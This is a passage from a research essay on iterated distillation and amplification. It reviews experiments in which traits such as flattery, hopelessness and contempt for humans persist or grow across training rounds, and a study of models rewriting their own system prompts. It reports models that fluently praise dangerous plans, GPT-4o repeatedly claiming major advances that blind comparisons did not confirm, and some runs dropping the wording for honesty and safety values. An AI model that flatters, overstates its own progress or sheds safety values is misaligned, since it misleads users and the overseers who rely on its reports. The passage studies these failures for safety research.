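In one set of experiments, each new model started from the original and learned from its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. Traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. With enough training examples, bliss persisted for 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew in a few narrow settings. For example, the belief in luck grew when the first trait-bearing model had learned from 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40. With 26 examples at the start, the belief almost disappeared by round 6.

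A second set of runs used free-form documents instead of advice and tested three of the traits on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs showed growth: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for risky advice.

Roe and colleagues also repeated selected advice experiments with new random seeds. The table shows how many of the repeated runs showed growth.

| Trait | Same first trait-bearing model | That model retrained too |
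|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarting each round | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the latest model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flattery | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 cases in the middle column, so growth was fairly repeatable for that trait and rare for the others. The last column is less reassuring than it looks because many retrained models probably never acquired the trait, which left later rounds with nothing to strengthen. For hopelessness and flattery, a difference of two training examples could determine whether the first model acquired the trait.

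When a trait did grow under imitation, the answers usually became less coherent. The luckiest model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. A developer would quickly notice such incoherence, but flattering models stayed fluent while they praised dangerous plans.

#### Preference training can push a trait further each round

Traits grew much more often with DPO. Each round continued training from the latest model, using its answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Bliss grew strongly, contempt for humans moderately and risky advice only slightly. Belief in luck also grew in most settings. Coherence scores often remained high, though sentences became much shorter.

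Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth. In the one exception, scores rose briefly and levelled off after the second round. Roe and colleagues conclude that the danger comes mainly from continual training. Continual training is probably only part of the cause, because they found no growth when a model trained continually on its own documents without any comparisons. Growth also seems to require a steady push away from the original model's answers.

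The distillation method should therefore matter a great deal for IDA. If the next model imitates the team's answers and restarts from a common base, the closest evidence suggests traits will rarely grow. If it learns from the person's approval and continues from the latest model, the DPO results are more relevant. The 2018 experiments fall between these two cases because they combined imitation with continuous training.

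Two problems limit this comparison. First, when a trait persists for 20 rounds, those rounds have also failed to correct a mistake. Second, Roe and colleagues asked similar questions in every round, while each IDA model takes on tasks that its predecessor could not do. Armstrong points out that good behaviour on the old tasks does not guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. In a reply to his post, one reader argues that the trait to preserve is a general disposition to help users and keep them in control, which may tolerate small errors better than a detailed set of values would. None of the seven traits tests this claim.

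### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied a related loop that changes a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. The weights stay the same, so nothing is distilled into the model and an unwanted change is easy to undo. In each round, the model drafts new instructions, tests them in conversations, and either adopts them or declares that it has finished. Stroganov ran the loop 54 times with six models, usually for at most 20 rounds, and extended one run with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 101 rounds.

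Most of the measurable benefit came at the beginning. Stroganov took 76 comparisons from runs in which the model had been told to improve itself, and had a model do a blind comparison of the answers from before and after a change. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. The first set of instructions beat having none in 9 of 16 comparisons. Later changes won only 9 of the remaining 60.

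GPT-4o kept reporting major advances, but in 20 comparisons between its first change and its 96th version, the judge never reliably preferred either answer. GPT-5.1's instructions grew from about 800 to 2,400 words, and its changes lost 8 comparisons and won 3. Claude Opus 4.5 won 7 of 10 and always stopped within a few rounds in this mode. None of the models accounted for the possibility that the difference between two test conversations was due to chance. A person supervising IDA could easily make the same mistake, especially in later rounds, when the real gains are small.

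Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as stated values in most runs of every model. Even so, 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped the vocabulary for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Some of these losses occurred because the model shortened its instructions, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut them to eight words. Stroganov measured the wording of the instructions, so the losses may not have changed behaviour. Each model's weights also stayed fixed, which had a stabilising influence by giving it the same underlying habits in every round. IDA would have this influence only if each distillation preserved those habits.

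### An experiment that could settle more of this

A better test of IDA would start with a capable current model and run for at least ten rounds on questions that people can split into smaller ones. The experimenters would need to know the answers but keep them out of both amplification and distillation. Questions about long legal files or recent scientific results might work, as long as the harder ones require new kinds of knowledge and not just more repetitions of the same step. Each round should use new training questions, so that a plateau could not result from running out of new problems. A separate test set should stay the same throughout and cover a wide range of difficulty.

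The loop also needs competitors that start from the same model and use the same total computation:

| Version | Procedure | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The person works with copies of the latest model, and the next model learns from the team | – |
| Frozen helpers | The same, but the helpers are always copies of the original model | Whether better helpers make later rounds more useful |
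| Sampling | The original model makes many attempts, a vote selects answers, and one distillation follows | Whether splitting and repetition beat extra attempts |
| One deep tree | Copies of the original model split questions through many levels, and one distillation follows | Whether repetition beats deeper splitting |

The frozen-helpers version is the most important addition. If the full loop's advantage over it widens from round to round, the gains are building on one another. If both improve at the same pace, the model is only learning more from the same kind of teacher.

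After every round, the experimenters should test the model and the amplified team separately to see how far the team outperforms the model and how much of that advantage distillation preserves. They should also measure pass@k for a small and a large k, how often two helpers make the same mistake, and the strength of a few traits. For questions without a single right answer, they could use Stroganov's blind comparisons with the order of the answers swapped.

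Detecting small gains requires a large test. If accuracy is around 60 percent and the two models are tested on independent sets of problems, with one attempt per problem, each set needs about 4,800 problems for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same problems several times would reduce that number. A longer run also makes it easier to tell whether the total gain has a limit. In the example with gains of 8, 4 and so on, the limited and unlimited sums differ by 0.7 points after three rounds but by more than 7 after ten.

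Human time may be the largest expense. The 2018 tasks used at most 24,000 examples each. If a person needs five minutes to split a question, that many would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The experimenters could train a model to imitate the person, as Christiano and colleagues did, but they should record how often people corrected it. Otherwise a successful result would not show whether the person or the imitating model had sustained progress from round to round.

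If the loop stalls, the measurements should help explain why. If the team stays well ahead of its model, the problem is probably distillation, and a larger network would be worth trying. If the team's lead disappears on hard questions but returns when a more skilled person splits them up, the overseer was the limit. If coverage falls and the helpers' mistakes become more alike, the helpers have probably become too narrow. Bringing back some helpers from earlier rounds should then restore part of the lead.
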